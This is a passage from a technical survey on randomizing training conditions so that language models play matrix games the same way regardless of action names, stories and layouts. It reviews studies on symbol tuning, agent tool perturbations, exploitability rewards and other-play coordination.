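Tobin's detectors transferred because they ignored texture. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) gives a condition under which training encourages this. Each observation $o(x,e)$ depends on a relevant property $x$, such as an object's position, and an irrelevant property $e$, such as its texture, that is independent of $x$. Training minimizes the prediction error averaged over both. If the correct answer $y$ does not depend on $e$, minimizing this error pushes the network towards ignoring $e$.

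A robot hand can't ignore friction in the same way, because the right finger movement depends on it. Its policy had a memory, and Akkaya and colleagues found good evidence that the policy used this memory to identify its environment. Over 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which settled at around 4 seconds. When the researchers wiped the memory mid-trial, the next flip was slow again. They could also predict from the memory, with over 80% accuracy, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, although they had never trained the policy to store this.

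Memory also matters a great deal in the theory. Chen, Hu and colleagues prove that the shortfall of a policy with memory grows roughly with $\sqrt{H}$ over $H$ steps, provided the set of settings is finite and the policy can always get from any state to any other reasonably quickly. The shortfall per step therefore shrinks as the task gets longer. A policy without memory cannot identify its setting, and in the worst case its shortfall grows in proportion to $H$.

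A payoff-invariant policy ignores the framing when it chooses an action. Memory is still useful in a repeated game, since the policy may need to learn how its opponent plays. But a policy that recognizes a framing and switches to the action that earned high payoffs under it is not invariant, even if it does well in every training game.

Randomized training could produce this policy if the stories carried information. Suppose stories about friends came with more cooperative opponents than stories about business. In a game where the best action depends on the opponent's action, a model would then earn more by recognizing the story. To prevent this, the designer has to draw the framing independently of both the payoffs and the opponent.

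An object's position doesn't depend on its texture, but the correct reply does depend on the action names, so in the notation above the answer $y$ depends on $e$. The underlying action stays the same. A payoff-invariant policy therefore has to ignore the names when choosing an action and use them only to translate that action into a reply. In that step it adapts to the current names, much as the hand adapts to friction.

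### Arbitrary labels in language models

In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained models to do this kind of translation. They used classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative, with a few solved examples in the prompt before the question. A model can often ignore the examples because the instructions and labels such as "positive" already make the task clear. Wei and colleagues removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as "Foo" and "Bar", so that only the examples showed what each label meant.

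They fine-tuned Flan-PaLM, a family of Google models from 2022, on 22 datasets with about 30,000 arbitrary labels. They then tested the models on 11 other datasets. When a test used arbitrary labels, they drew them from about 270,000 held out of training. The table gives average accuracy before and after tuning. Random guessing would score 42.4%.

| Model | Natural labels, with instructions | Arbitrary labels, with instructions | Arbitrary labels, no instructions |
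|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 63.9 → 57.6 | 42.4 → 58.2 | 44.2 → 52.8 |
| 62 billion parameters | 74.3 → 75.5 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 50.5 → 60.3 |
| 540 billion parameters | 82.2 → 84.4 | 70.7 → 80.0 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

All three models did much better with unseen labels. With natural labels, the two larger models improved slightly, but the smallest lost 6.3 points. Wei and colleagues suggest that tuning a small model this way may override its prior knowledge.

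Wei and colleagues then ran the test that most resembles swapping Cooperate and Defect. They flipped the natural labels, so that the examples marked positive reviews as "negative" and negative reviews as "positive". Before symbol tuning, the models scored far below chance because they kept answering with the usual meanings. Symbol tuning raised their accuracy by 26.5 to 34.0 points, even though the training data contained no flipped labels. On average, this brought them only to about chance, although they did better on some datasets.

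So training on meaningless labels made the models rely less on the usual meanings of words, but didn't reliably teach them to follow new ones. This suggests that a training set for games should include the loaded words, with their meanings swapped in half the prompts. Game prompts are easier in one respect, because the payoff table defines each name and the model doesn't have to infer its meaning from examples.

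### How many tasks it takes

A model can also fit a randomized training set by memorizing it. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, measured how much task variety prevents this. They trained small transformers from scratch on tasks made from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each task scrambled the images with its own random linear transformation and reassigned the ten digit labels at random. The transformer received a sequence of labelled images and had to predict the label of the next one.

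When trained on few tasks, the networks memorized them, so they did well from the first image of a sequence and didn't improve with more examples. When trained on more tasks, they used the examples to identify the training task, which helped on those tasks but not on new ones. They learned from the examples in new tasks only when they were large enough and trained on at least $2^{13}=8{,}192$ tasks. A network trained on digits then classified pictures of clothing with 62% accuracy after 99 labelled examples.

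The figure of 8,192 comes from experiments with small networks and scrambled images, and there is no reason to expect the same threshold for games. A pretrained model can already read a table, so it may need far less variety. But a policy can still earn full reward on a fixed set of prompts by memorizing the answer to each one, no matter how evenly the designer balances the labels. The number of distinct prompts therefore matters as well as the balance.

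*Towards Understanding the Relationship between In-context Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) makes a similar point about sequence-to-sequence tasks, in which a model turns one string into another. A model trained on a small dataset may memorize the answers instead of using the examples in its prompt. Giving the same input token more than one output label during training can prevent this.

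### Perturbing the tools of an agent

More recent work has applied domain randomization to language models that act through software tools, such as a weather service or a booking system. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, took 199 single-turn tasks from five existing benchmarks and altered them in 22 ways, most of which they traced to bug reports from real systems. The alterations fall into four groups:

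- **Observation:** typos in the user's request, and paraphrases of the request or of the tool descriptions.
- **Action:** an extra tool that has the same name as the correct one, or that does something similar but wrong.
- **Reward:** misleading names, descriptions or response times attached to the tools. (The name refers to what makes a tool worth choosing and has nothing to do with the reward in training.)
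- **Transition:** an error message, such as a timeout, after the model's first tool call. The model then has to try again.

Across 21 models, observation changes lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Action changes mostly lowered it by 10 to 20 points, transition errors by about 30 and reward changes by about 40. Larger models were not reliably more robust. However, the largest open model had 32 billion parameters and the only closed one was OpenAI's o4-mini, so the results may not describe current frontier models.

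The reward changes most closely resemble loaded action names. In the typical failure, the model picked a tool whose name suggested it was fast or cheap, even though its description listed a higher cost. A model that cooperates because an action is called Cooperate makes a similar mistake.

Zhou and colleagues kept an existing reinforcement-learning recipe, GRPO on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and changed only the training data. They replaced its 4,000 clean examples with about the same number of altered ones, drawn evenly from the 16 observation, action and reward types. They left out transition errors so they could use them to test transfer. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

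| Qwen2.5-3B | Clean tasks | Observation | Action | Reward | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.8 | 59.4 | 41.3 | 16.2 | 37.1 |
| Trained on clean tasks | 63.8 | 61.8 | 49.5 | 18.8 | 32.3 |
| Trained on altered tasks | 64.3 | 63.4 | 49.6 | 31.2 | 41.2 |

Randomized training raised accuracy on reward changes by more than 12 points over clean training, without reducing accuracy on clean tasks. It made no difference to accuracy on action changes, although the training data contained many of them. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model's capacity limits its ability to tell apart two tools with the same name.

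The gain on transition errors is their most surprising result, since the model had never trained on any. The gap between accuracy on clean tasks and on tasks with transition errors was 31.5 points after clean training and 23.1 after randomized training, a reduction of about 27%. But the gap was only 23.7 points before any reinforcement learning. Clean training had made the model worse at recovering from errors, and randomized training helped mainly by avoiding that damage. Compared with the model before reinforcement learning, accuracy after randomized training was 4.1 points higher on transition errors and 3.5 points higher on clean tasks.

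Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference between the two trained models to persistence. The model trained on clean tasks failed 808 transition tests, and in 47% of those it gave up without making another tool call. The model trained on altered tasks failed 702 and gave up in 34% of them. Persistence is useful in an agent, but it is not evidence that the model learned to ignore irrelevant wording.

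A smaller experiment tests that more directly. Zhou and colleagues trained one model on observation and action changes only, and another on the same number of examples with reward changes included. Accuracy on reward changes was 18.8% for the clean baseline, 23.0% for the first model and 30.3% for the second. The first model therefore achieved roughly a third of the second's improvement without any training on misleading tool names or descriptions. If the same holds for games, randomizing letters and layouts would help somewhat with an unfamiliar kind of story, but including such stories in training would help considerably more.

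In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine randomization with a schedule much like the one for the robot hand. Their agents practise on clean tasks and on noisy versions with vague or inconsistent users and faulty tools. Up to half the attempts at each task are noisy. The method adds more noise once the success rate on noisy attempts comes within 5 percentage points of the rate on clean ones. It also scores noisy attempts only against other noisy attempts, so the harder conditions do not count against the model.

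Compared with the same underlying algorithm without added noise, this raised the average success rate on a noisy benchmark of retail customer service from 31.8% to 36.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.7% to 43.2% for Qwen3-32B. Chen, Cai and colleagues also report gains on clean benchmarks.

### Transfer to a different environment

Those tests changed parts of a familiar task, whereas Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, changed the whole environment, including the kind of knowledge it requires and the commands it accepts. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, each in one of five text environments (a web shop, a search engine, a crafting game, a household and a grid world), and tested each trained model in all five.

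In the environment a model had trained in, scores rose by an average of 51 points for the smaller model and 41 for the larger. In the other four, they rose by 3.3 and 3.4 points. Some gains were larger where two environments shared a skill. Training on the search engine raised the larger model's score in the web shop by 18 points, because the model had learned to write better queries.

Transfer could also be negative. The larger model's web shop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training in the grid world. Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the grid world's interface, which lists the valid actions at every step, and did badly without that list. This can't be the full explanation, because the same training raised the smaller model's web shop score from 15.3 to 28.4. The conference version of the paper, *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*,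 describes the transfer as "unstable".

Training on a mixture of all five environments gave good results across them, but left no unseen environment to test on. *AgentRefine* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2025) also attributes poor generalization to overfitting on a few hand-made environments. To address this, it generates a wide variety of environments and trains on examples in which a model corrects its own mistakes.

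These results suggest that a model trained only on payoff tables followed by a list of allowed answers may do badly when the same game is described in a paragraph of prose or comes up during a negotiation. Tennant and colleagues' models handled payoffs written as sentences, but those prompts were otherwise close to the training prompts.

### Randomizing a game

The table below lists the main features that a designer could randomize in a matrix game, with a precaution for each.

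| Feature | How to vary it | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Action names | Use ordinary words, letters, numbers and invented strings | Give each name each meaning equally often, including loaded words and the lower number in a pair |
| Row and column order | Reverse the rows, the columns and the order in the text | Vary these independently of the names |
| Payoff scale | Multiply by a positive number and add a constant | Include fractions as well as large numbers |
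| Story | Change the setting, the characters and the tone | Keep the player's stated goal the same |
| Roles | Make the model the row player or the column player, under different job titles | In an asymmetric game, move the payoffs along with the role |
| Language | Translate the whole prompt | Check that every version asks the player to maximize the same thing |

Rescaling payoffs during training makes sense if the designer wants the model to use them only to rank gambles, but not if the stakes should matter. Training also has to vary the underlying payoffs.

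*Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) distinguishes domain randomization, which changes the simulator's own settings, from data augmentation, which alters an observation after the simulator produces it. By that definition, a new story is data augmentation, since a program can add it to a finished game. With new action names, the program that computes the reward must also translate the model's reply back into the right action.

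Fifty pairs of names with two assignments each, two row orders, two column orders, ten payoff scales, thirty stories, two roles and five languages give 1.2 million versions of a single game. A run with 100,000 prompts would cover less than a tenth of them. But if the designer draws each feature independently, every story still appears more than 3,000 times, each time with different names and layouts, which is enough to make any one feature useless as a guide to the right action. The model could still learn a habit tied to a rare combination, such as one story in one language.

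### Coverage, cost and capacity

Randomization gives no guarantee about framings unlike any in training. When simulator settings form a continuous range, Chen, Hu and colleagues' guarantee requires that training has some chance of drawing a setting close to the real one and that the policy's reward changes smoothly between neighbouring settings. Without these conditions, the shortfall can grow in proportion to the length of the task.

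"Close" has an obvious meaning for friction but not for stories, where even a small edit can matter. Removing the game's name changed how Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's smallest model played. A designer can't tell in advance whether thirty stories about business and friendship are close to one about a hospital. The practical answer is to hold out whole categories, such as every medical story or one entire language, and test the model on them. New letter pairs are a much weaker test because they resemble the pairs in training.

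The computing and labor required depend on what varies. Training OpenAI's robot hand took 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines several months and produced about 13,000 years of simulated experience. Varying text takes far less computing. Zhou and colleagues trained each of their models in about nine hours on two graphics processors, and 1,000 steps of symbol tuning took 16 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model. In games, shuffling names and layouts takes almost no effort. Varying stories and translations takes more work, because someone has to check that the new versions have not changed the player's goal or the rules.

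Small models may not be able to learn everything that the randomization requires. The smallest Flan-PaLM lost accuracy on natural labels, and Kirsch and colleagues' networks generalized only above a certain size. In the robot experiments, policies trained on a fixed range from the start learned more slowly when the range was wider. Under heavy randomization, a model with 2 billion parameters that has to answer in one word might learn nothing better than guessing. Letting it reason first would probably help, since it could find its own payoffs in the table before comparing them.

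Widening the range gradually made training faster for the robot hand, but doing the same with action names is risky. A model trained on one fixed set of names for its first thousand steps could get stuck choosing one of them, as some of Mishra and colleagues' models did with option A. It seems safer to shuffle names and listing order from the first step and to add stories, languages and extreme payoff scales later.

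Even with good coverage, domain randomization penalizes a framing-dependent choice only when that choice earns fewer points. When two actions earn the same number of points, a model can choose between them based on the story without losing any, unless the designer adds an explicit penalty for inconsistency.

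## Training on freshly generated payoff matrices

The payoffs are the easiest part of a game to randomize, since a program can draw new numbers for every prompt. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3.5-9B on a new two-player zero-sum game at every step. In these games, one player's gain is the other's loss. The prompt gave the payoffs as numbers, with no story, title or action names. The model could not recognize the game, and it gained no extra reward from a habit such as always choosing the first row.

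### The model before training

Before training, the model answered textbook games perfectly but solved only 34% of random 2×2 games, 18% of 3×3 games and 2% of 5×5 games. Adding three solved examples to the prompt made it perform worse, and its success rate on 2×2 games fell to 10%. Nie and colleagues conclude that the model had been recalling the answers to famous games instead of working them out.

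Recall is probably only part of the explanation. Large random matrices seldom have an equilibrium in which each player sticks to one action, so solving them takes more arithmetic than most textbook games. The model also had to reply in a strict format, with a list of probabilities for each player. The larger Qwen3-32B produced a valid reply only 8% of the time, so its score of about 1% is weak evidence of how well it grasps strategy. Still, 34% on 2×2 games is poor, because choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad (maximin) solves 72% of them.

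The low baseline doesn't carry over to easier games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) gave a range of models 490 prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs and no other context, and the vast majority of the models chose the equilibrium. A model can find a dominant action by making two comparisons. (It may also recognize a prisoner's dilemma from the pattern of its payoffs.)

### Exploitability

To score an answer, Nie and colleagues calculate how much the players could gain by deviating from it. Let $A$ be the table of the row player's payoffs, and let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the row and column players assign to their actions. The exploitability of the pair is

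$$E(A,p,q)=\max_i\,(Aq)_i-\min_j\,(p^{\top}A)_j.$$

The first term is the most the row player could earn against $q$. The second is the least the row player could earn with $p$. The difference is the sum of what each player could gain by switching strategies alone, and it is zero exactly when the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

Take this small game, where the numbers are the row player's payoffs and the column player gets the negative of each.

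| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 2 | −1 |
| **Row 2** | −1 | 1 |

Suppose both players choose each action half the time. Against an even mix of columns, row 1 gives the row player (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 and row 2 gives 0, so the first term is 0.5. Against an even mix of rows, column 1 gives the row player 0.5 and column 2 gives 0, so the second term is 0. The exploitability is the difference, 0.5. In equilibrium, each player chooses the first action with probability 2/5, both terms equal 0.2, and the exploitability is 0.

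Nie and colleagues then normalize the exploitability by dividing it by twice the payoff range, 2 × 3 = 6 here, and subtract the result from 1 to get the reward. The even mix earns about 0.92, while "always row 1, always column 1" has an exploitability of 3 and earns 0.5. They count a game as solved if the normalized exploitability is below 0.10. The even mix passes in this game, at 0.083, although it isn't the equilibrium. Even mixing solves 18% of the 2×2 games in their test set but only 4% of the 5×5 games.

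Exploitability has two advantages as a training reward. The model can't learn to exploit a fixed opponent's habits, because there is no fixed opponent. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) raises this as a risk of training on game outcomes. The model also writes down its probabilities instead of randomizing, which language models do badly without a tool.

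### Two ways to train

In the first method, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce exact solutions that a standard optimization program had computed for each game. The second method, which Nie and colleagues call VERGE, used GRPO. The model proposed eight answers to each game and received the exploitability reward for each, without access to the solution. Both methods used only 2×2 and 3×3 games, ran for 2,000 steps and adjusted less than 1% of the model's parameters.

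Nie and colleagues expected the exploitability reward to be the steadier signal when payoffs change. If no payoff in the table changes by more than $\delta$, the exploitability of a given pair of strategies changes by at most $2\delta$. A solver's answer can change sharply even when the payoffs barely change. In matching pennies, the solution is an even mix for any positive prize, but if the prize is zero, every strategy is an equilibrium and a typical solver returns a pure one.

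The more obvious approach would be self-play, with the model rewarded for winning. Nie and colleagues prove that one natural version of this teaches the model nothing. Suppose the program scores the same answer $y$ once as the row player, for a reward of $r$, and once as the column player, for $-r$, and puts both scores into one GRPO group. The rewards in the group average zero, so with $\sigma$ for their standard deviation, the two contributions to the update are

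$$\frac{r}{\sigma}\nabla\log\pi(y)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\nabla\log\pi(y)=0.$$

Self-play with separate copies of the model, or with separate groups for the two roles, avoids this cancellation.

### Transfer to larger matrices

Success on 5×5 games rose from 2% to 61% with solver answers and to 37% with the exploitability reward, although neither method trained on games larger than 3×3. For these figures, a game counts as solved if any of four sampled answers passes. The table also gives the success rate of the first answer alone. All figures are percentages, and those for the trained models are averages over three training runs.

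| Method | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, best of four | 34 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Solver answers, best of four | 100 | 97 | 61 | 32 |
| Solver answers, first answer | 100 | 84 | 33 | 12 |
| Exploitability reward, best of four | 85 | 66 | 37 | 18 |
| Exploitability reward, first answer | 77 | 50 | 21 | 7 |
| Maximin rule | 72 | 74 | 28 | 10 |

Picking the best of four answers requires calculating the exploitability of each one, and nobody would do that for a deployed model. First-answer rates are therefore a fairer comparison with maximin, which also gets one attempt. On 5×5 games, the solver-trained model only just beats maximin, by 33% to 28%, and the model trained on exploitability scores below it. Both still do much better than the untrained model, whose first answer never passed at 5×5 or 7×7. Some of the training did transfer, but maximin, a crude rule of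 thumb, would have done about as well on the larger games.

The exploitability reward also gave very uneven results. Its three runs, which differed only in random seed, solved 58%, 40% and 14% of the 5×5 games. A repeat with 150 games per size gave similar results, with an average of 42% and a standard deviation of 18 points, compared with 63% and 1 point for solver answers.

The exploitability method's hoped-for robustness to new payoff distributions also did not hold up in further testing. In an initial test on 8×8 games with normally distributed payoffs, one run of the method solved 83% of games, while the solver-trained model solved 50%. With 100 games and three runs of each, the exploitability method averaged 36% and the solver-trained model 49%, and the exploitability runs again varied widely. Nie and colleagues withdraw the claim of an average advantage and attribute much of the variation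 to badly formatted answers.

The output format also limited how well the results generalized to larger games. When Nie and colleagues trained on games from 3×3 to 5×5 instead, the solver-trained model's success at 7×7 rose from 32% to 62%. But at 12×12 its share of valid replies dropped from 99% to zero, because it could no longer write a list of twelve probabilities.

### Testing for invariance

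These prompts identify actions only by position, so reordering the rows and columns relabels the actions. When Nie and colleagues reordered the rows and columns at random, the reward changed by 0.019 to 0.054 on average. Adding a constant to the payoffs or multiplying them by a positive number changed it by 0.029 to 0.044. They say the model approximately respects the symmetries that any method for solving games must respect.

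That is encouraging, but the tests compare rewards, not strategies. In the small game above, if the column player uses the equilibrium mix, exploitability is 0.2 whether the row player picks row 1 with probability 1/2 or 1/3. A model could switch between these two strategies whenever the rows changed places, and the test would show no difference. Converting the answers back to the original row order and comparing the probabilities, as Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues do in their robustness score, would catch this. The changes are also larger than they look, since an answer passes or fails on a margin of 0.10.

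The rescaling result may also not show how the model handles changes in payoff scale. Nie and colleagues divided every training matrix by its payoff range, which gave all of them the same spread. If they did the same to the rescaled test matrices, the division would have cancelled the multiplication before the matrices reached the model.

Nie and colleagues also tested whether the model could ignore irrelevant actions. They enlarged 3×3 games to 12×12 by adding rows that gave the row player lower payoffs than any in the original game, and columns that did the same for the column player. Neither player has any reason to use the new actions, so the equilibrium stays the same. The solver-trained model solved 95% of these enlarged games but only about 1% of ordinary 12×12 games. When the added entries were random instead, so the new actions mattered, it solved 6%.

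They take this as evidence that training taught the model to recognize dominated actions. A simpler explanation is possible, at least if the original game was always in the top-left corner, as it was in the version with random filler. A model trained only on games up to 3×3 might solve the first three rows and columns and write zeros everywhere else. This approach would succeed when the added actions are useless and fail when they matter, which is the pattern Nie and colleagues found. Shuffling the rows and columns of the enlarged games would distinguish between the two explanations.

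### Fresh numbers within a single game

Nie and colleagues drew every kind of zero-sum game at random. In *Strategy, Not Payoffs*, Caiata, Pulyassary and colleagues (2026) trained each model on a single game, and their results show why variety matters. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each of 49 small open models, of at most 3 billion parameters, on each of 15 classic games. Every example had new payoffs that fitted the game's definition, random capital letters for the actions and a random listing order, and the prompts never named the game. Each copy learned to give the equilibrium action, or to mix actions in the equilibrium proportions, and was then tested on the other 14 games.

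This is close to the randomization recipe for a single game, but without the stories. Copies trained on the prisoner's dilemma did well on Deadlock and Compromise, two other games where defecting is dominant. But training did not transfer meaningfully in either direction between these three games and Harmony, where cooperating is dominant.

Harmony might pay 4 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, with 3 for a lone defector and 1 for a lone cooperator. Cooperating earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. A model that had learned to compare its own payoffs and choose the dominant action would have handled this game as easily as the prisoner's dilemma, so the copies had evidently learned something else. One rule that would work in training is to pick the action that earns more than the other player gets when the two choose differently. This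 rule gives the right answer in the prisoner's dilemma, Deadlock and Compromise, but the wrong one in Harmony. It resembles the spiteful policy and is just as insensitive to its own payoffs. Averages over 49 models can't show which rule any of them learned, and larger models that reason before answering may well do better.

The pair of games accounted for 77% of the variation in transfer scores, and the model for about 3%. Training on Chicken, the Entry Game or Pure Coordination helped most on average. None of those three games has an action that is always best, so the equilibrium target was a mixture. The training set therefore needs games in which the ranking of the payoffs changes and the right action changes with it, because new payoffs with the same ranking are not enough.

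In *GIFT*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on nine classic matrix games together, using several prompt templates that varied the wording and context of the instructions. The reward was 1 for an action consistent with a Nash equilibrium and 0 otherwise. Success on the matrix games rose from 7% to 44% for Qwen2.5 1.5B and from 40% to 64% for the 7B version. Varying the templates comes closer to randomizing framings, but Lyu and colleagues aimed to improve broader abilities such as reasoning and social understanding. Their main evaluations don't compare play under familiar wordings with play under new ones.

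Their method of varying the payoffs contains an error. Besides adding or subtracting 100, they multiplied some payoff tables by −1, which they say preserves the equilibria, but in general it doesn't. Their prisoner's dilemma pays 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 to a lone defector and 0 to a lone cooperator. After the change of sign, cooperating earns −3 against a cooperator, where defecting earns −5, and 0 against a defector, where defecting earns −1, so cooperation becomes the dominant action. If the program recalculated the correct answer afterwards, the mistake was useful, because the model had to notice when the right action changed. If the program kept the old answer, it rewarded defection in a game where cooperating is better.

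Rewarding any equilibrium action can also create ties. In Battle of the Sexes, two players want to meet but prefer different places. Each action belongs to some equilibrium, so if a program rewards both, the policy's choice between them can still depend on the wording.

### From numbers to stories

Nie and colleagues varied the payoffs thoroughly in training but barely changed the presentation. Every prompt was a numerical matrix, and every reply was a pair of probability lists. The results don't show how the model would play if the same matrix described two firms or two friends. The training never included the word "Cooperate", so it gave the model no incentive to unlearn the tendency that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found, in which the word itself triggers cooperation.

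*GT-HarmBench* compared realistic scenarios with and without explicit payoff numbers. Averaged over 14 models, adding the numbers raised the share of equilibrium choices in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken by 7.7 percentage points and lowered the share of choices that were best for everyone combined by 10.6 points. Seeing a table of numbers seems to make models more calculating, and a model trained only on tables might play that way only when it sees one.

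*Pedagogical Games* provides evidence that training on numbers can affect behaviour in text-based settings. It fine-tuned models on purely numerical games with explicitly defined moral rewards and no moral language, and harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments fell by up to 35%. The effect required environments whose complexity matched the model's ability, and iterated public goods games, in which each player repeatedly decides how much to contribute to a pot that benefits the whole group.

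So a tendency learned from numbers can carry over to situations that look nothing like the training prompts. It's less clear that this helps with payoff invariance, because a model that had become more cooperative everywhere would also do less harm, whether or not it used the payoffs. Tennant and colleagues saw a hint of this general cooperativeness when their model, trained with fixed labels, kept cooperating in a game where defection was better for both players. Testing invariance requires presenting the same game in several forms, since harmful actions measure disposition instead.

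Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) came nearer to such a test in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o on reasoning and optimal choices calculated from the payoffs of games such as the prisoner's dilemma. One version maximized its own payoff, while the other also gave weight to what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Both then set prices in a simulated market with two firms, under one prompt that implicitly encouraged collusion and another that stressed competition.

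The original GPT-4o changed its prices most between the two prompts, the self-interested version changed them less, and the moral version changed them least. The self-interested version charged the equilibrium price with the competitive prompt and a higher price with the collusive one. Training on payoffs thus reduced but didn't remove the effect of wording in a setting the models had not trained on. As with Lorè and Heydari's stories, some of the remaining difference may reflect a change of goal rather than a mistake.

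No published experiment appears to have tested the proposal directly by training a language model on several stories for the same games, rewarding it according to the payoffs, and measuring whether it plays those games the same way under new stories. The closest is *Large Model Strategic Thinking, Small Model Efficiency* (Lore, Sepehr Ilami and Heydari, 2024), which gave a large model 20 scenarios combining different social contexts with different social dilemmas and fine-tuned a smaller model on its answers. The stories varied, as the proposal requires, but the smaller model was trained to imitate the larger one and was not rewarded according to the payoffs. If the larger model cooperated with friends and defected in business, a perfect imitator would learn to do the same.

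## Relabelling each player's actions separately

Randomized framings penalize a fixed habit most clearly in games like the prisoner's dilemma, where one action is better whatever the other player does. But many games have several equilibria, and a player's best action depends on which one the other player is aiming for. If two copies of a model train together, they can use a shared label or story to settle on an equilibrium. Training then rewards the sensitivity to framing that the designer wanted to remove.

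Suppose two players each choose between two actions, and both earn 1 point if they choose the same one. A payoff-invariant policy has to choose at random, so two copies of it match half the time. A policy that picks the action whose name comes first in the alphabet earns 1 point every time against a copy of itself. Shuffling the names from prompt to prompt doesn't lower this policy's score, because both copies are given the same names.

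Two copies can also use stories to coordinate. In one version of Battle of the Sexes, meeting at the first place pays the row player 2 and the column player 1, meeting at the second pays the reverse, and failing to meet pays nothing. The copies could meet at the first place in stories about friends and at the second in stories about business. If both kinds of story are equally common, each copy averages 1.5 points. If the copies instead ignore the story, the names and the roles, and each goes to its own favourite place with probability $x$, each averages $3x(1-x)$ points, which is at most 0.75.

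### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. They earn a shared reward of 1.0 if they both pull the same one of the first nine levers, 0.9 if they both pull the tenth, and nothing if they pull different levers.

Players trained together through self-play settle on one of the nine better levers and earn 1.0. Players from separate training runs may settle on different levers, so they match only one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. The tenth lever is the only one with a unique payoff, so two strangers who both recognize this can choose it and earn 0.9. Self-play gives players no reason to choose it, because training partners earn more by matching on any other lever.

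| Rule | With a copy, same labels | With a copy, separately drawn labels | With a partner from another self-play run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull one fixed 1.0 lever | 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Pull a random 1.0 lever | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Pull the 0.9 lever | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The zero in the last column matters because agents may be trained against such partners. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) points out that an agent trained to do well with self-play partners would learn to choose at random among the first nine levers. The tenth lever is a good choice only if enough partners reason the same way. If a share $p$ of them pull it and the rest spread evenly over the other nine, it earns $0.9p$ and any other lever earns $(1-p)/9$, so the tenth is better once $p$ exceeds about 11%.

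### Other-play

Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, trains a policy to coordinate with randomly relabelled copies of itself. Let $\Phi$ be the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged. In the lever game, these are the reorderings of the nine equal levers. Let $J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$ be the average reward when player 1 follows $\pi^1$ and player 2 follows $\pi^2$. Self-play maximizes $J$ itself. Other-play maximizes

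$$J_{OP}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\big[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\big],$$

where $\phi$ is a uniformly random relabelling and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is player 2's policy with its actions relabelled.

Relabelling both players' actions in the same way leaves the reward unchanged, so a second random relabelling $\phi_1$ can go on both policies at no cost. Player 2's policy then carries the combination of $\phi_1$ and $\phi$. Because $\phi$ is uniformly random, this combination is uniformly random too, whatever $\phi_1$ happens to be. Calling it $\phi_2$ gives

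$$J_{OP}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\phi_1,\phi_2}\big[J(\phi_1(\pi^1),\phi_2(\pi^2))\big],$$

with two independent draws. Each player in effect plays an even mixture of all the relabelled versions of its policy. "Always pull lever 3" becomes "pull each of the nine equal levers one time in nine", which earns 0.11. No relabelling in $\Phi$ moves the tenth lever, so pulling it still earns 0.9.

During training, each player receives its own random relabelling at the start of every episode. Hu and colleagues call this an asymmetric kind of domain randomization because the two players act in differently labelled versions of the same environment.

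Whether training finds the best policy may still depend on where it starts. If both players pull the tenth lever with probability $q$, the other-play objective is $0.9q^2+(1-q)^2/9$, which is lowest at $q\approx0.11$ and rises on either side. A policy that begins by pulling all ten levers equally often has $q=0.1$, so following the exact gradient would lead it away from the tenth lever. Hu and colleagues report that their agents still learned to pull it in an experiment with 30 random seeds. A language model that starts out strongly favouring some other option might not learn to do so.

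### Relabelling in a prompt

Hu and colleagues assume that the designer already knows the game's symmetries. Their networks learned a game by playing it, without reading a payoff table, so a relabelling that swapped the tenth lever with another would have given them a different game.

A text prompt removes much of this difficulty. A program can freely choose separate action names and a separate listing order for each player, then print the payoffs under those names. Because the payoffs are always shown, players can still recognize the 0.9 lever. The program needs no list of symmetries, because levers with the same payoff are equally likely to get any given name. The listing order also has to differ between the players. Otherwise, they could still use the convention "pull the first 1.0 lever in the list", an arbitrary rule that works only because both players follow it. Stories also need to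 be varied separately, so one player could read about two firms while the other reads about two farmers.

The designer still needs to know a game's symmetries to work out the highest score that a label-blind policy can reach. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* that finding these symmetries is in general as hard as finding the symmetries of a graph, although some restricted versions of the problem take only polynomial time. Small games are easy to check. A game with two players and two actions each has only eight candidate symmetries, including those that swap the players.

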